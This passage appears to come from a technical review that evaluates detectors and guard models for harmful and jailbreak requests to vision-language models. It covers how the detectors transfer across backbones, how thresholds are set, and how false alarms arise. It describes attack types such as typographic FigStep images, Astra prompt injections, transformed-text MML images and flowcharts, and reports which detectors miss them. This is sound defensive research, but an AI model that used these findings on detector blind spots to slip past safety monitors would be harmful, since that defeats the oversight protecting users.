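Some existing datasets offer partial controls. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) introduces VLMSafe-420, which has 420 pairs of harmful and harmless inputs, 44 of them typographic. In one of its sample text pairs, the harmful prompt asks the model to write instructions and the harmless one asks it to describe an object. A detector could separate these by the kind of task, a shortcut similar to the one Wang and colleagues found. Also, with only 44 typographic pairs, a detector that raised no false alarms on the harmless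 images could still have a false positive rate as high as about 7%.

*FVH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, matches harmless and harmful pictures more loosely. Its 200 harmless pictures have the same visual forms as its harmful ones, including guides, comics, app screens, documents and notices. The researchers generated the harmless pictures from everyday scenarios and checked that they contained nothing harmful. The benchmark can't isolate the effect of the wording because it doesn't pair each harmful request with a harmless version. But the harmless pictures resemble the text-heavy pictures many people send to a VLM, and a detector that raised no false alarms on the 200 would probably have a false-alarm rate below 1.5% on similar pictures.

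For RCS, the most informative version of this check would run the detector from the held-out test, with its threshold unchanged, on harmless requests shown as images of text in FigStep's style. If the detector flagged few of them, its success on FigStep would be good evidence that it had learned something about harm that carries over to a new form of input. If it flagged nearly all of them, that success could come from recognising images of text.

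## Which parts of a detector carry over to another model?

Companies often replace their VLMs, but a hidden-state detector is fitted to one backbone. When the backbone changes, the stored hidden states and the classifier's weights usually become useless. The operator can still reuse the labelled requests used to produce them, and sometimes the settings, but will probably need a new threshold.

### Why the old weights don't work

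A classifier can fail on a new backbone even when the hidden states are the same size. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved classifiers between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, two text models with the same number of layers and the same hidden-state size, and the classifiers performed at chance.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) compares the weights of classifiers for Mistral, Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma-4 models. The cosine similarity between any two was within 0.02 of zero. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value, so these classifiers were no more alike than chance would predict.

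Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, explain how models that behave identically can differ inside. A model gets its output scores by multiplying the final hidden state h by a matrix W. Suppose another model has the hidden state Ah and the matrix WA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix. Its output scores are the same:

(W A⁻¹)(A h) = W h

A model's behaviour doesn't determine which numbers make up its hidden states, but a detector depends on those numbers. Suppose a detector uses the first of two numbers in the hidden state as its score and flags anything above 2. In the old model, a harmful request has the hidden state (3, 1) and a benign one has (1, 3), so the detector classifies both correctly. If a new model stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, the harmful request is at (1, 3) and the benign one is at (3, 1), so the detector misclassifies both.

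### What an operator can reuse

| Part of the detector | On a new backbone |
|---|---|
| Method | Works if the operator has access to the hidden states |
| Labelled requests | Reusable, but the new backbone must process each one again |
| Layer range, as a share of the model's depth | Sometimes reusable |
| Other settings, such as the number of neighbours | Sometimes reusable |
| Threshold | Usually needs resetting |
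| Stored hidden states and classifier weights | Unusable without a map between the two models |

Processing the labelled requests again is fairly quick. SALLIE has roughly 64,000 of them, and Gemma-3-4B took 0.17 seconds for an input of 1,000 tokens, not counting the vision encoder. At that speed, the whole set would take about three hours. Collecting and labelling the requests is much more work.

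The relative depth of the best layers can vary between models. For Hua and colleagues' contrastive method, the best layers were relatively deeper in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in LLaVA-1.6-7B, so a layer range copied from one model to the other could miss them.

Some settings can even carry over from a text model to a VLM. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which introduced the text detector MTK, reports that it still works on LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. The researchers replaced its reference examples with 300 benign and 300 malicious multimodal ones and kept every other setting. But all the benign test inputs came from MM-Vet, so the test has the same weakness that makes other detectors look good on pictures of text.

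An operator could also keep the detector on the old backbone and run that backbone only to screen requests. Azov and colleagues suggest something similar for closed models but didn't test it. This setup requires an extra pass through a VLM, and the old and new models may interpret the same picture differently.

### SALLIE's score and its three regimes

SALLIE is a useful test case because Azov and colleagues varied how much of the detector they refitted for each backbone. Its score is the malicious share of an input's k nearest labelled examples, averaged over a range of layers:

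score = (1/|L|) × Σ_l (malicious neighbours at layer l) / k

L is the set of layers in the range. With three neighbours per layer and four layers, an input might have 2, 3, 3 and 1 malicious neighbours. Its score would be 9/12, or 0.75, so a detector with a threshold of 0.70 would flag it.

Besides k, the layer range and the threshold, there is a setting for compressing the hidden states with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the examples vary most. Text and images have separate settings. The three regimes differ in which settings they keep:

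- **Shared settings:** every backbone uses the same settings and the same threshold, with the layer range given as a share of depth.
- **New threshold only:** each backbone gets its own threshold and keeps the other shared settings.
- **Full calibration:** the researchers search for all the settings again on each backbone.

In all three regimes, each backbone processes the labelled examples itself.

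To find the shared settings, Azov and colleagues tried 175 combinations on Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-vision. For each one, they took the lowest threshold that kept false alarms within 0.1% on both backbones' validation data. This limit was met by 53 combinations for text and 74 for images, so these two backbones, at least, share many workable settings. For each input type, the researchers kept the combination that missed the fewest attacks. No combination met the limit when they included SmolVLM2-2.2B, so they left it out of the search. They also left out Gemma-4-E2B, the held-out backbone.

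### When a new threshold is enough

The table gives F1 on the test data, then the threshold each backbone needed in the second regime. The shared thresholds were 0.70 for text and 0.90 for images.

| Backbone | Input | Shared settings | New threshold only | Full calibration | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Text | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3 | Images | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
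| Phi-3.5 | Text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Phi-3.5 | Images | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| SmolVLM2 | Text | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| SmolVLM2 | Images | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Text | 0.62 | 0.79 | – | 0.59 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Images | 0.68 | 0.98 | – | 0.61 |

The thresholds explain most of the pattern. A shared threshold had to work for both Gemma-3 and Phi-3.5, so the backbone that gave benign inputs higher scores determined it. For images this was Gemma-3, which needs 0.90 by itself, so resetting its threshold changes nothing. Phi-3.5 needs only 0.68. At 0.90 it must have caught about a third of the 646 image attacks, and at 0.68 it caught 630, with no false alarms on 460 benign images. This resembles the earlier two-number example, where a constant offset left the ranking intact but put the threshold in the wrong place. For text, Phi-3.5 determines the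 shared threshold and Gemma-3 gains from a new one.

The best evidence that settings can transfer comes from Gemma-4-E2B. With a new threshold, the detector caught 623 of the 646 image attacks and wrongly flagged three benign images. It did worse on text, where it caught 609 of 913 attacks and wrongly flagged 14 of 600 benign inputs (2.3%), well above the 0.1% limit. But this is only one held-out backbone, and it comes from the same developer as Gemma-3.

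Setting a threshold this way requires only benign examples, because the lowest threshold within the false-alarm limit also catches the most attacks. But the benign examples must resemble real traffic. About 98% of the benign text used for validation was exam questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, while the test used reading questions, everyday instructions and hotel reviews. With its new threshold, the Gemma-3 version wrongly flagged 4.3% of the benign test text.

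SmolVLM2 did badly in every regime. For text, no threshold met the limit, so some benign inputs must have had almost entirely malicious neighbours. Its F1 with shared settings was 0.68, lower than the 0.75 a detector would score by flagging every text input in this test. F1 also doesn't show how errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. The Gemma-3 version scored 0.71 on images by missing 45% of the attacks and raising no false alarms, which might suit a service that must avoid blocking harmless pictures.

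For comparison, Azov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-Mini to judge the same inputs, and it reached an F1 of 0.98 on text and 0.85 on images. Like a guard model, this judge doesn't need refitting when the backbone changes.

### Full calibration can make things worse

On Phi-3.5, searching again for every setting instead of using the shared ones lowered the F1 on images from 0.99 to 0.96. The new settings caught the 16 attacks the shared ones had missed, but wrongly flagged 49 benign images, up from none. The search had included the shared settings, so the new ones must have done at least as well on the validation data.

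The new threshold was only 0.06. Each picture has 88 neighbours, 11 at each of eight layers, so five or six malicious ones are enough to flag it. This threshold worked on the 1,000 benign validation images, which came from a single source, but it wrongly flagged 37% of LLaVA-Bench, a small set of ordinary image questions.

Validation results also predicted other test results poorly. The fully calibrated Phi-3.5 version missed 3% of text attacks in validation and 34% in the test. SmolVLM2's miss rate on images rose from 29% in validation to 72% in the test. Searching over more settings can fit the validation data more closely, but that helps little when the test attacks and benign inputs come from other sources.

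Full calibration on images raised Gemma-3's image F1 from 0.71 to 0.83. The search selected the second half of Gemma-3's layers for images and the first half for text. For images, it selected the second quarter of layers on Phi-3.5 and the last quarter on SmolVLM2, so no single relative depth was best across the three models.

### One source that Gemma-3 misses completely

The 140 pictures of text that SALLIE missed completely with Gemma-3 and caught with Phi-3.5 are prompt injections from a set called Astra, which the researchers drew in eight colour schemes. Both versions were fully calibrated. The table shows the results for each source:

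| Source of image attacks | Number | Caught with Gemma-3 | Caught with Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench | 306 | 99% | 100% |
| FigStep | 200 | 76% | 100% |
| Astra | 140 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 646 | 71% | 100% |

Gemma-3 may well have recognised the harmful content in the Astra pictures. When Azov and colleagues averaged its hidden states over all positions instead of using only the last, the detector caught 76% of the pictures and wrongly flagged 1.7% of benign images. The same change raised the false-alarm rate on text above 80%, so it isn't a general remedy. The threshold may also have contributed to the misses. In its usual form, the Gemma-3 version flags a picture only if about 95% of its neighbours are malicious, and some missed pictures could have scored just below that.

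The perfect result on Phi-3.5, with no misses in 646 attacks, is also compatible with a small true miss rate. If the attacks are independent, the usual 95% confidence interval extends to a miss rate of about 0.6%, because a detector that misses 0.57% of attacks would still have a 2.5% chance of catching all 646. The Gemma-3 results suggest that the attacks aren't independent, because a detector can miss a whole source at once. In that respect the test is closer to three observations than to 646, and it is weak evidence of how often the detector would miss a fourth source on Phi-3.5.

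### The contrastive method on the same backbones

Azov and colleagues tested KCD, one of two contrastive detectors from Hua and colleagues, with three random seeds on each backbone. They chose thresholds using SALLIE's rule. The false alarm rates below are averages over the seeds.

| Backbone | F1 for each seed, text and images together | Benign text flagged | Benign images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
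| Phi-3.5 | 0.96, 0.94, 0.85 | 32% | 9% |
| Gemma-3 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.65 | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLM2 | 0.02, 0.42, 0.11 | 7% | 1% |

The low result for Gemma-3 comes mostly from text, where F1 was 0.94 and 0.95 for two seeds but 0.32 for the third. SALLIE has no random training step, so it gives the same result every time. With full calibration, its F1 over text and images was 0.87 on Phi-3.5, 0.84 on Gemma-3 and 0.52 on SmolVLM2. KCD usually scores higher on Phi-3.5 but raises many more false alarms on text.

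The threshold rule made a large difference. Hua and colleagues chose thresholds that maximise a mixture of F1 and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of benign inputs that pass). With that rule, KCD flagged about 90% of benign images on all three backbones.

Hua and colleagues' tests suggest that retraining can disturb the threshold even when it barely affects the ranking. The false positive rate of their other detector, MCD, varied widely between runs on LLaVA-1.6, but its AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. KCD's ranking was less stable on some backbones than others. At each model's best layer, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.9 points on LLaVA-1.6 and 3.5 points on Qwen2.5-VL. An operator who retrains one of these detectors for a new backbone should probably try several seeds and check the false positive rate of the version they keep.

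SmolVLM2 was the weakest backbone for both SALLIE and KCD, so its hidden states may separate harmful and benign inputs less clearly. It is the smallest of the three models. Its developers report instruction tuning, while Phi-3.5's developers also report safety training. Azov and colleagues point out that the models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

### Mapping one model's hidden states onto another's

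If the labelled requests are gone, or a supplier can't share them, an operator may have only the finished classifier. In the example with the swapped numbers, harmless sentences are enough to repair it, with no labelling needed. If one sentence gives (2, 5) in the old model and (5, 2) in the new one, and another gives (4, 1) in the old and (1, 4) in the new, the swap is obvious.

Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, ran 600 unlabelled sentences through six language models and, for each pair, found the rotation that best lined up the two sets of hidden states. They then used that rotation to move linear classifiers from one model to the other. On XSTest, the moved classifiers had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for classifiers trained directly on the new model.

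Maps more flexible than a rotation matched the sentences better but transferred the classifiers less well. Averaged over four tasks, the AUROC was 0.88 with a rotation and between 0.81 and 0.85 with the alternatives. Ordinary sentences vary mostly along a limited set of directions, and a flexible map tends to shrink the others, even if a classifier depends on them. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it doesn't shrink any direction.

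A map fitted to typed sentences may be poor along directions that vary mainly with pictures, so a map for a VLM detector would probably need to be fitted to harmless pictures as well. Alpman and Altun found a comparable effect with text. Replacing some of the sentences used to fit the map with code, dialogue and other languages raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89 on a prompt-injection test from an unfamiliar source.

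The moved classifier still needs a threshold suited to the data. Alpman and Altun set the threshold so that the classifier flagged 5% of benign prompts from a prompt-injection dataset, but it then flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. A classifier trained directly on the new model flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the change of data rather than the map. When they instead set the threshold on safe XSTest prompts, the moved classifier caught 81% of the unsafe XSTest prompts at a false positive rate of about 5%, and the directly trained one caught 86%.

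Other methods have had more mixed results. Bakker and Louizos describe each input by its angles to several hundred fixed examples, so that every model produces the same kind of list. A classifier trained on these lists predicted whether a model's answer to a prompt would be unsafe. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the AUROC was 0.95 when the training and test models were the same and 0.86 when they differed. It fell to 0.63 on Gemma-3-12B, which was not among the models used for development. That estimate is rough because few of the model's answers were unsafe.

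Lee and Kondor moved five classifiers from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral-7B through a map that keeps only the directions a set of classifiers uses. The toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93. The jailbreak classifier, whose task is closest to detecting disguised requests, had the worst result of the five, with its AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.67.

Two studies map a safety direction from one model to another using only harmless inputs. *PRISM* (2026) maps from smaller language models to larger ones, and *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) maps between image generators. Both use the direction to change a model's behavior rather than to detect harmful requests, and neither transfers a detector of harmful image requests from one VLM to another.

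An operator who still has the labelled requests has little reason to use a map, and Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the original texts are available. On XSTest, their moved classifier was only about as good as one trained on four labelled examples from the new model.

### Updates to the same model

An update usually changes a model's hidden states less than a switch to an unrelated model does. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear classifiers on two language models, then ran them without retraining on various updated versions of those models. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered the classifiers' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43%.

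A small drop in AUROC can still matter at a strict threshold. Across all updates, the harmfulness classifiers' median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by ten percentage points. In a follow-up test, Duan realigned the updated models' hidden states with the old ones without using labels, which repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

Tsatsos found that harm classifiers kept their AUROC on models trained further from the same base, but raised more false alarms when the threshold was left unchanged. On the base models, the classifiers wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 38% to 68% on versions trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Even after an update that leaves AUROC almost unchanged, an operator should therefore measure false alarms again before relying on the old threshold.

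## Can new examples or broader training close the gap?

When a detector misses a new kind of request, its developers can collect some examples and retrain it. This takes little compute for a hidden-state detector because only a small classifier has to change. Developers can also try to prepare for unknown attacks by training a detector without any attack examples, or by training a guard model on a much wider range of harmful content.

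### A few examples of a new attack

Verma and colleagues tested how quickly a detector can adapt, using the text version of OMNIGUARD, which classifies requests from the hidden states of a single layer. It initially performed at about chance on harmful requests wrapped in program code, but fewer than five examples brought it close to 100%.

Hua and colleagues' contrastive detector failed on attacks spread over several messages, but became useful after 5 to 10 new harmful examples. Even that few can move similar attacks much closer to the harmful side.

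Both tests used typed text. No one seems to have published a test of how much a detector improves when given a few examples of a new kind of typographic or encoded image. The closest result comes from the fine-tuning that taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read words hidden in pictures, but that changed the VLM's image encoder, not a detector.

A few examples may be enough if the backbone can already interpret the picture. If it can't decode base64 in a picture, five harmful examples can only train the detector to recognize what base64 pictures look like, and it would probably also flag the harmless wine-stain question in base64. Adding five harmless base64 pictures would discourage that shortcut, but the detector would then have no information for separating harmful pictures from harmless ones.

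### A detector that trains without attacks

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, avoid attack examples altogether. Their detector, Learning to Detect (LoD), trains on openly harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless questions from GQA, a visual reasoning dataset. An image generator made a matching picture for each one. LoD works in five steps:

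1. At every layer of the VLM, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is harmful from the hidden state at the last position. The classifiers train on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.
2. LoD keeps the layers where the classifier is right at least 90% of the time on another 100 pairs.
3. Each request becomes a short list of probabilities, one for each of these layers.
4. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild the lists for 320 harmless requests.
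5. LoD flags a new request if the autoencoder rebuilds its list badly.

If p_l is the probability at layer l and p̂_l is the rebuilt value, the score is

error = Σ_l (p_l − p̂_l)²

Suppose there are four layers and the autoencoder rebuilds every list as 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. A harmless request with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 has an error of 0.01. An attack with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5 has an error of 0.77.

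LoD and JailDAM both use an autoencoder, but only LoD works from the VLM's own hidden states. In theory, an attack can change the model's final answer and still leave signs of harm in earlier layers. The average probability of harm was indeed higher for attacks than for harmless requests, though lower than for openly harmful ones.

The layer classifiers may be recognising the dataset rather than detecting harm. They passed 90% accuracy by the fourth layer, which Liang and colleagues attribute to the extra information in the pictures. But GQA consists of short questions about a scene, such as whether a vehicle is tall, while AdvBench consists of prompts about harmful acts, so phrasing alone could separate them. Training on HarmBench instead of AdvBench barely changed the average results, but this doesn't rule out the phrasing explanation, because HarmBench prompts also look nothing like GQA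 questions.

### How LoD does on new kinds of image

The test used six attacks that did not appear in training. The two directly relevant here are FC-Attack, which presents a request as a flowchart, and MML, which uses pictures of transformed text, such as mirrored words. The benign inputs came from MM-Vet v2. Recall is measured at a 1% false positive rate.

| Backbone | Flowcharts, AUROC | Flowcharts, recall | MML, AUROC | MML, recall |
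|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.990 | 47.7% | 0.965 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.000 | 99.9% | 0.925 | 0% |
| CogVLM | 0.990 | 70.5% | 0.880 | 0% |

LoD's flowchart results are good evidence that a detector can catch a new kind of typographic image without being trained on it. HiddenDetect caught none of the flowcharts at the same false positive rate. But the test included no harmless flowcharts, so LoD could be reacting to their format rather than their harmful content.

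An AUROC of 0.965 and a recall of zero can both be correct because the MML scores are so close together. On LLaVA, they all fell between 0.44 and 0.54, while benign scores averaged 0.11 and went as high as 0.75, so a few benign inputs scored higher than every MML attack. A threshold of 0.25 catches all of the attacks with about 10% false alarms, but a threshold high enough to reduce false alarms to 1% misses all of them.

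The narrow range also suggests that the score depends very little on what each request asks for. On LLaVA, MML scores had a standard deviation of 0.014, compared with 0.085 to 0.238 for the other attacks with published figures. MML inputs include long typed instructions, and LoD may be reacting mainly to those. In the one example that Liang and colleagues print, the typed text also contains words from the request, so a detector could flag it without reading the picture. The test didn't include harmless requests with the same instructions, which would show whether LoD can tell them from harmful ones.

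In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, an October version of the work, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) took the main benign test inputs from SEED-Bench instead. LoD then averaged an AUROC of 0.9999 over five attacks on each of the three backbones, and it caught every MML attack at a 1% false positive rate. With MM-Vet v2 as the benign set, the same version of LoD averaged between 0.968 and 0.982. On LLaVA, the highest score for any SEED-Bench input was 0.24, compared with 0.75 for MM-Vet v2. The near-perfect result therefore depends on an easy set of benign inputs.

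LoD passed one harder check for false alarms. Its average scores for harmless exam questions about art, computer science and mathematics were mostly similar to or lower than its average scores for MM-Vet v2, though computer science and mathematics scored slightly higher on some backbones. Every subject's average was well below the average for any attack.

### LoD against an adapted detector

The October version also compares LoD with GradSafe, which analyses gradients, which measure how the model's output would change if its weights changed. GradSafe can run without training or adapt to labelled examples. For the adapted version, the researchers used ToxicChat, a dataset of typed conversations between people and chatbots. The table gives the average AUROC over five attacks, with SEED-Bench as the benign set.

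| Backbone | GradSafe | Adapted GradSafe | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.953 | 0.854 | 1.000 |
| CogVLM | 0.755 | 0.892 | 1.000 |

Adapting GradSafe on ToxicChat helped on CogVLM and hurt on Qwen2.5-VL. On LLaVA, the results for all five attacks are identical to four decimal places, which may be a copying error. ToxicChat contains no attack images, so the comparison doesn't show how well GradSafe would do if adapted on a few such images.

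GradSafe is also better than LoD at detecting MML attacks. Against MM-Vet v2, its AUROC without adaptation was between 0.985 and 1.000. On CogVLM, it caught every MML attack at a 1% false positive rate but almost no attacks of the other five types.

Another experiment added openly harmful requests to the training of LoD's autoencoder. This raised AUROC on MML for every backbone (from 0.880 to 0.991 on CogVLM, for example). But it lowered AUROC on JOOD, an attack that transforms inputs into unfamiliar forms, from 0.989 to 0.900 on Qwen2.5-VL. The averages over all six attacks barely changed on two backbones and fell by about 0.01 on the third. Extra examples can evidently improve detection of one attack and worsen detection of another, so a developer who adds some should retest the detector on the old attacks.

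Fitting LoD to a new backbone took 14 seconds once the hidden states were available. Checking an input took 0.25 to 0.62 seconds, including the VLM's own processing.

### Selecting the neurons involved in an attack

JailNeurons, the method from Gan and colleagues, trains on attacks but discards most of each hidden state to try to keep only what different attacks have in common. The researchers call each number in a hidden state a neuron. They take successful attacks and look for a small set of neurons that would make the VLM refuse if they were turned down.

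For each layer, they learn a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for every neuron. The hidden state h becomes (1 − m) × h, and training minimises

λ × (sum of the mask values) + (error in predicting "Sorry")

The first term keeps the mask small. If a hidden state is (3, −1, 2) and the mask is (0.9, 0, 0.1), the layer passes on (0.3, −1, 1.8). With a mask cut-off of 0.4, only the first neuron counts as a JailNeuron. In the real models, fewer than 2% of neurons counted at the paper's settings. The detector collects the unmasked values of these neurons from every third or fifth layer, and a linear classifier uses them to label the input.

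Gan and colleagues trained one version on attacks from JailBreakV-28K and another on FigStep alone, with MM-Vet as the benign training data for both. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of at most 5%, first for LLaVA-1.5 and then for Janus-Pro. For the perturbed pictures, an algorithm made small changes to the pixels to get the VLM to comply.

| Training attacks | JailBreakV-28K | FigStep | Perturbed pictures |
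|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV-28K | 99.7% / 99.6% | 100% / 100% | 94.2% / 85.3% |
| FigStep | 73.2% / 83.8% | 100% / 100% | 52.4% / 77.6% |

Training on the more varied set gave better results on perturbed pictures, which were new to both versions. This may be because the neurons selected with that set overlapped more with those relevant to perturbed pictures. On LLaVA, the neurons selected with JailBreakV-28K included 48% of those the researchers found for perturbed pictures, while the neurons selected with FigStep included only 12%.

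JailBreakV-28K, which the detector trained on, already includes FigStep-style images, so the perfect FigStep score in the first row doesn't show how it handles a new image type. Results on typographic images would be more informative if the detector had trained only on other attacks. Gan and colleagues trained simpler classifiers, each using one layer, on perturbed pictures and tested them on FigStep and other data. On Janus-Pro, no layer reached 80% accuracy on every test set, whichever attack the classifiers trained on.

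### False alarms from JailNeurons

The choice of benign training data mattered at least as much as the choice of attacks. Each row below shows the false positive rate on LLaVA for a detector trained on JailBreakV-28K and one benign dataset. ScreenSpot and AndroidControl contain computer and phone screenshots.

| Benign training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Typed prompts | ScreenSpot | AndroidControl |
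|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0% | 0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Typed prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

The low flagging rates on screens in the first row are encouraging, because screens usually contain a lot of text and a detector that flagged any picture with lettering would have flagged far more of them. But a screenshot doesn't look much like a request written on a plain background, so this is only a partial check for that shortcut.

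Selecting neurons mainly reduced false alarms. Using every neuron in the chosen layers instead raised the false positive rate on typed prompts from 1.9% to 44.2% and lowered recall on perturbed pictures from 94.2% to 87.4%. In one comparison on Janus-Pro, changing the target word from "sorry" to "unfortunately" lowered accuracy on harmless typed prompts from 95.6% to 72.2%.

The detector still wrongly flags some harmless requests that sound harmful. On LLaVA, it flagged 39% of OR-Bench prompts and 17% of XSTest prompts. Gan and colleagues call these benchmarks stress tests and point out that commercial models also refuse many OR-Bench prompts. The results may matter more to an operator whose users often ask about crime, medicine or war.

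LoD tests new image types more strictly because it holds out every attack from training, including flowcharts and transformed text. JailNeurons holds out some attacks, but the training data for its published versions always includes typographic images. Their recall figures aren't directly comparable because the two use different backbones and false positive limits.

### Broader training for guard models

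A guard model can train on far more data than these small classifiers, and some guards also explain their verdicts. *OMNIGUARD: Unified Omni-Modal Guardrails with Deliberate Reasoning* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents OmniGuard-7B, which is unrelated to the hidden-state detector from Verma and colleagues. OmniGuard-7B accepts text, images, video and audio, and returns a verdict, the kinds of harm involved and a written explanation.

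The researchers collected more than 210,000 labelled samples, but only 2,240 of them, about 1%, pair text with an image. Larger models received each sample with its correct label and wrote an explanation for the label, and the guard learned to produce both the label and the explanation. Training updated all the weights of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a general-purpose model, and used eight H100 GPUs. Writing an explanation also slows the guard down in use, though the researchers don't measure by how much.

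The explanations helped a little. Compared with training on labels alone, they raised average F1 by 1.5 points on text, 1.2 on images, 1.6 on video and 2.1 on audio. They made a clearer difference on harmful combinations of text with video or audio, where training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the original.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the guard that each left out one modality:

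| Modality tested | F1 when included in training | F1 when left out |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Images | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Video | 78.9 | 76.6 |
| Audio | 64.6 | 65.1 |

Leaving a modality out of training lowered the guard's score by at most 3.4 points, which suggests that much of its training transfers across modalities. The text figures may contain an error, because the fully trained guard scored only 77.2 on text in the main results.

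This transfer is easier than it appears. Qwen2.5-Omni could already process all four modalities, so only the safety training was new. Video is also a sequence of images, and the version without image data still trained on about 60,000 video samples. The image benchmarks test whether a guard can recognize a picture that is unsafe by itself. A guard could learn this from video frames without learning to judge a written request in a picture.

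A speech program created one audio benchmark by reading typed prompts aloud, so this benchmark comes closer to changing the modality while keeping the wording the same. The guard did worse on these recordings when its training left out text. That suggests training on typed requests helped it judge spoken ones, and such training could also help with requests written in pictures.

The main results don't test that directly. They include MM-SafetyBench, which contains pictures of text, but combine its image types into one accuracy figure, and they include no benchmark of encoded images. The guard's results in *Omni-UBench* suggest that broad training helped it avoid false alarms but didn't fully cover typographic images.

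### Training for new categories of harm

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different kind of novelty and aimed to train a guard to recognise harm outside the list of categories it judges requests against. The training data was balanced across 29,070 text samples, 30,000 text-image samples and 27,954 images, partly because earlier guards had trained mostly on text.

ProGuard was trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B entirely by reinforcement learning, using eight H200 GPUs. The training process randomly removed categories from the list in the guard's instructions. If the right category was missing, the guard had to indicate this and suggest a name for it. The reward was larger when the suggestion was close in meaning to the real name or a synonym.

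Yu and colleagues report that ProGuard improved detection of risks outside the list by 52.6% and descriptions of them by 64.8%. However, removing a category from the instructions doesn't remove similar requests from the training data. It also changes only the type of harm, not the form of the input. A guard could recognise an unlisted harm in a typed request and still miss a familiar one in a QR code. The benchmarks for ProGuard's safety verdicts cover text, photographs and text-image pairs, but none is designed to test typographic or encoded images.

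ShieldVLM, another guard that reasons before giving a verdict, targets text and pictures that are harmful only in combination. That could help with a harmless-looking question about a photograph of a weapon, but reading an encoded request is a different problem.

These guards cost much more to train than LoD or JailNeurons, but they don't need refitting when the VLM changes.

### Safety awareness carried over from text

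Developers can also try to make the VLM itself respond to harmful pictures as it does to harmful text. Xiao and colleagues, who had found that VLMs move less towards refusal when the harm isn't stated in the typed words, published a method for this in September 2026. It adds a learned adjustment to the hidden states and leaves the model's weights unchanged. These are the attack success rates on FigStep:

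| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 31.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 22.8% | 0.4% |
| InternVL2-8B | 43.0% | 19.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.8% | 1.4% |

The adjustment's training data included 300 harmful samples from VLSBench and none from FigStep, so these results show transfer to a different set of typographic images. Training took about 30 minutes on four A100 GPUs. The method did less well on examples from another benchmark, HoliSafe, that pair harmful pictures with harmless text. Those attacks still succeeded 64.5% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, down from 92.5%.

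The gains don't come only from refusing more. On SIUO, where text and pictures that look harmless separately are unsafe together, Qwen3-VL-8B's share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. Scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed close to those of the original models. The harmless training samples came from one of those benchmarks, MM-Vet, so MME and L-Bench are better evidence that the models remained useful. On Gemma-3-12B, for example, the MME score fell from 2,111 to 2,084 and L-Bench from 81.7 to 81.3.

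This method changes the VLM's answers and gives no separate verdict, so its results can't be compared with a detector's recall and false positive rate. They do show that safety training on typed requests can help with typographic images if the VLM already refuses the typed versions reliably. Xiao and colleagues state this condition because a model that often answers openly harmful text has little safety awareness to transfer.

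## Do checks on consistency or on the answer depend less on the input type?

A detector can check for inconsistency instead of learning what harmful requests look like, for example by comparing a VLM's answers to slightly different copies of the same input. It can also monitor the answer, which is usually text even if the request was a picture. In principle, both approaches could handle a new kind of image without any examples of it.

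### Comparing answers to altered copies

JailGuard is based on the idea that attacks are fragile. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, argue that a small change to the input often makes an attack fail, while a harmless question still gets much the same answer. (They are not the group behind *Blind, Not Weak*.) The method works as follows:

1. JailGuard makes eight altered copies of the input. If the input is a picture, it rotates, blurs or simplifies the colours of each copy at random.
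2. The VLM answers every copy.
3. JailGuard converts the answers to vectors and measures the cosine similarity between each pair.
4. For answer i, it divides the similarities to all eight answers by their sum, which gives a list Q_i that adds up to 1.
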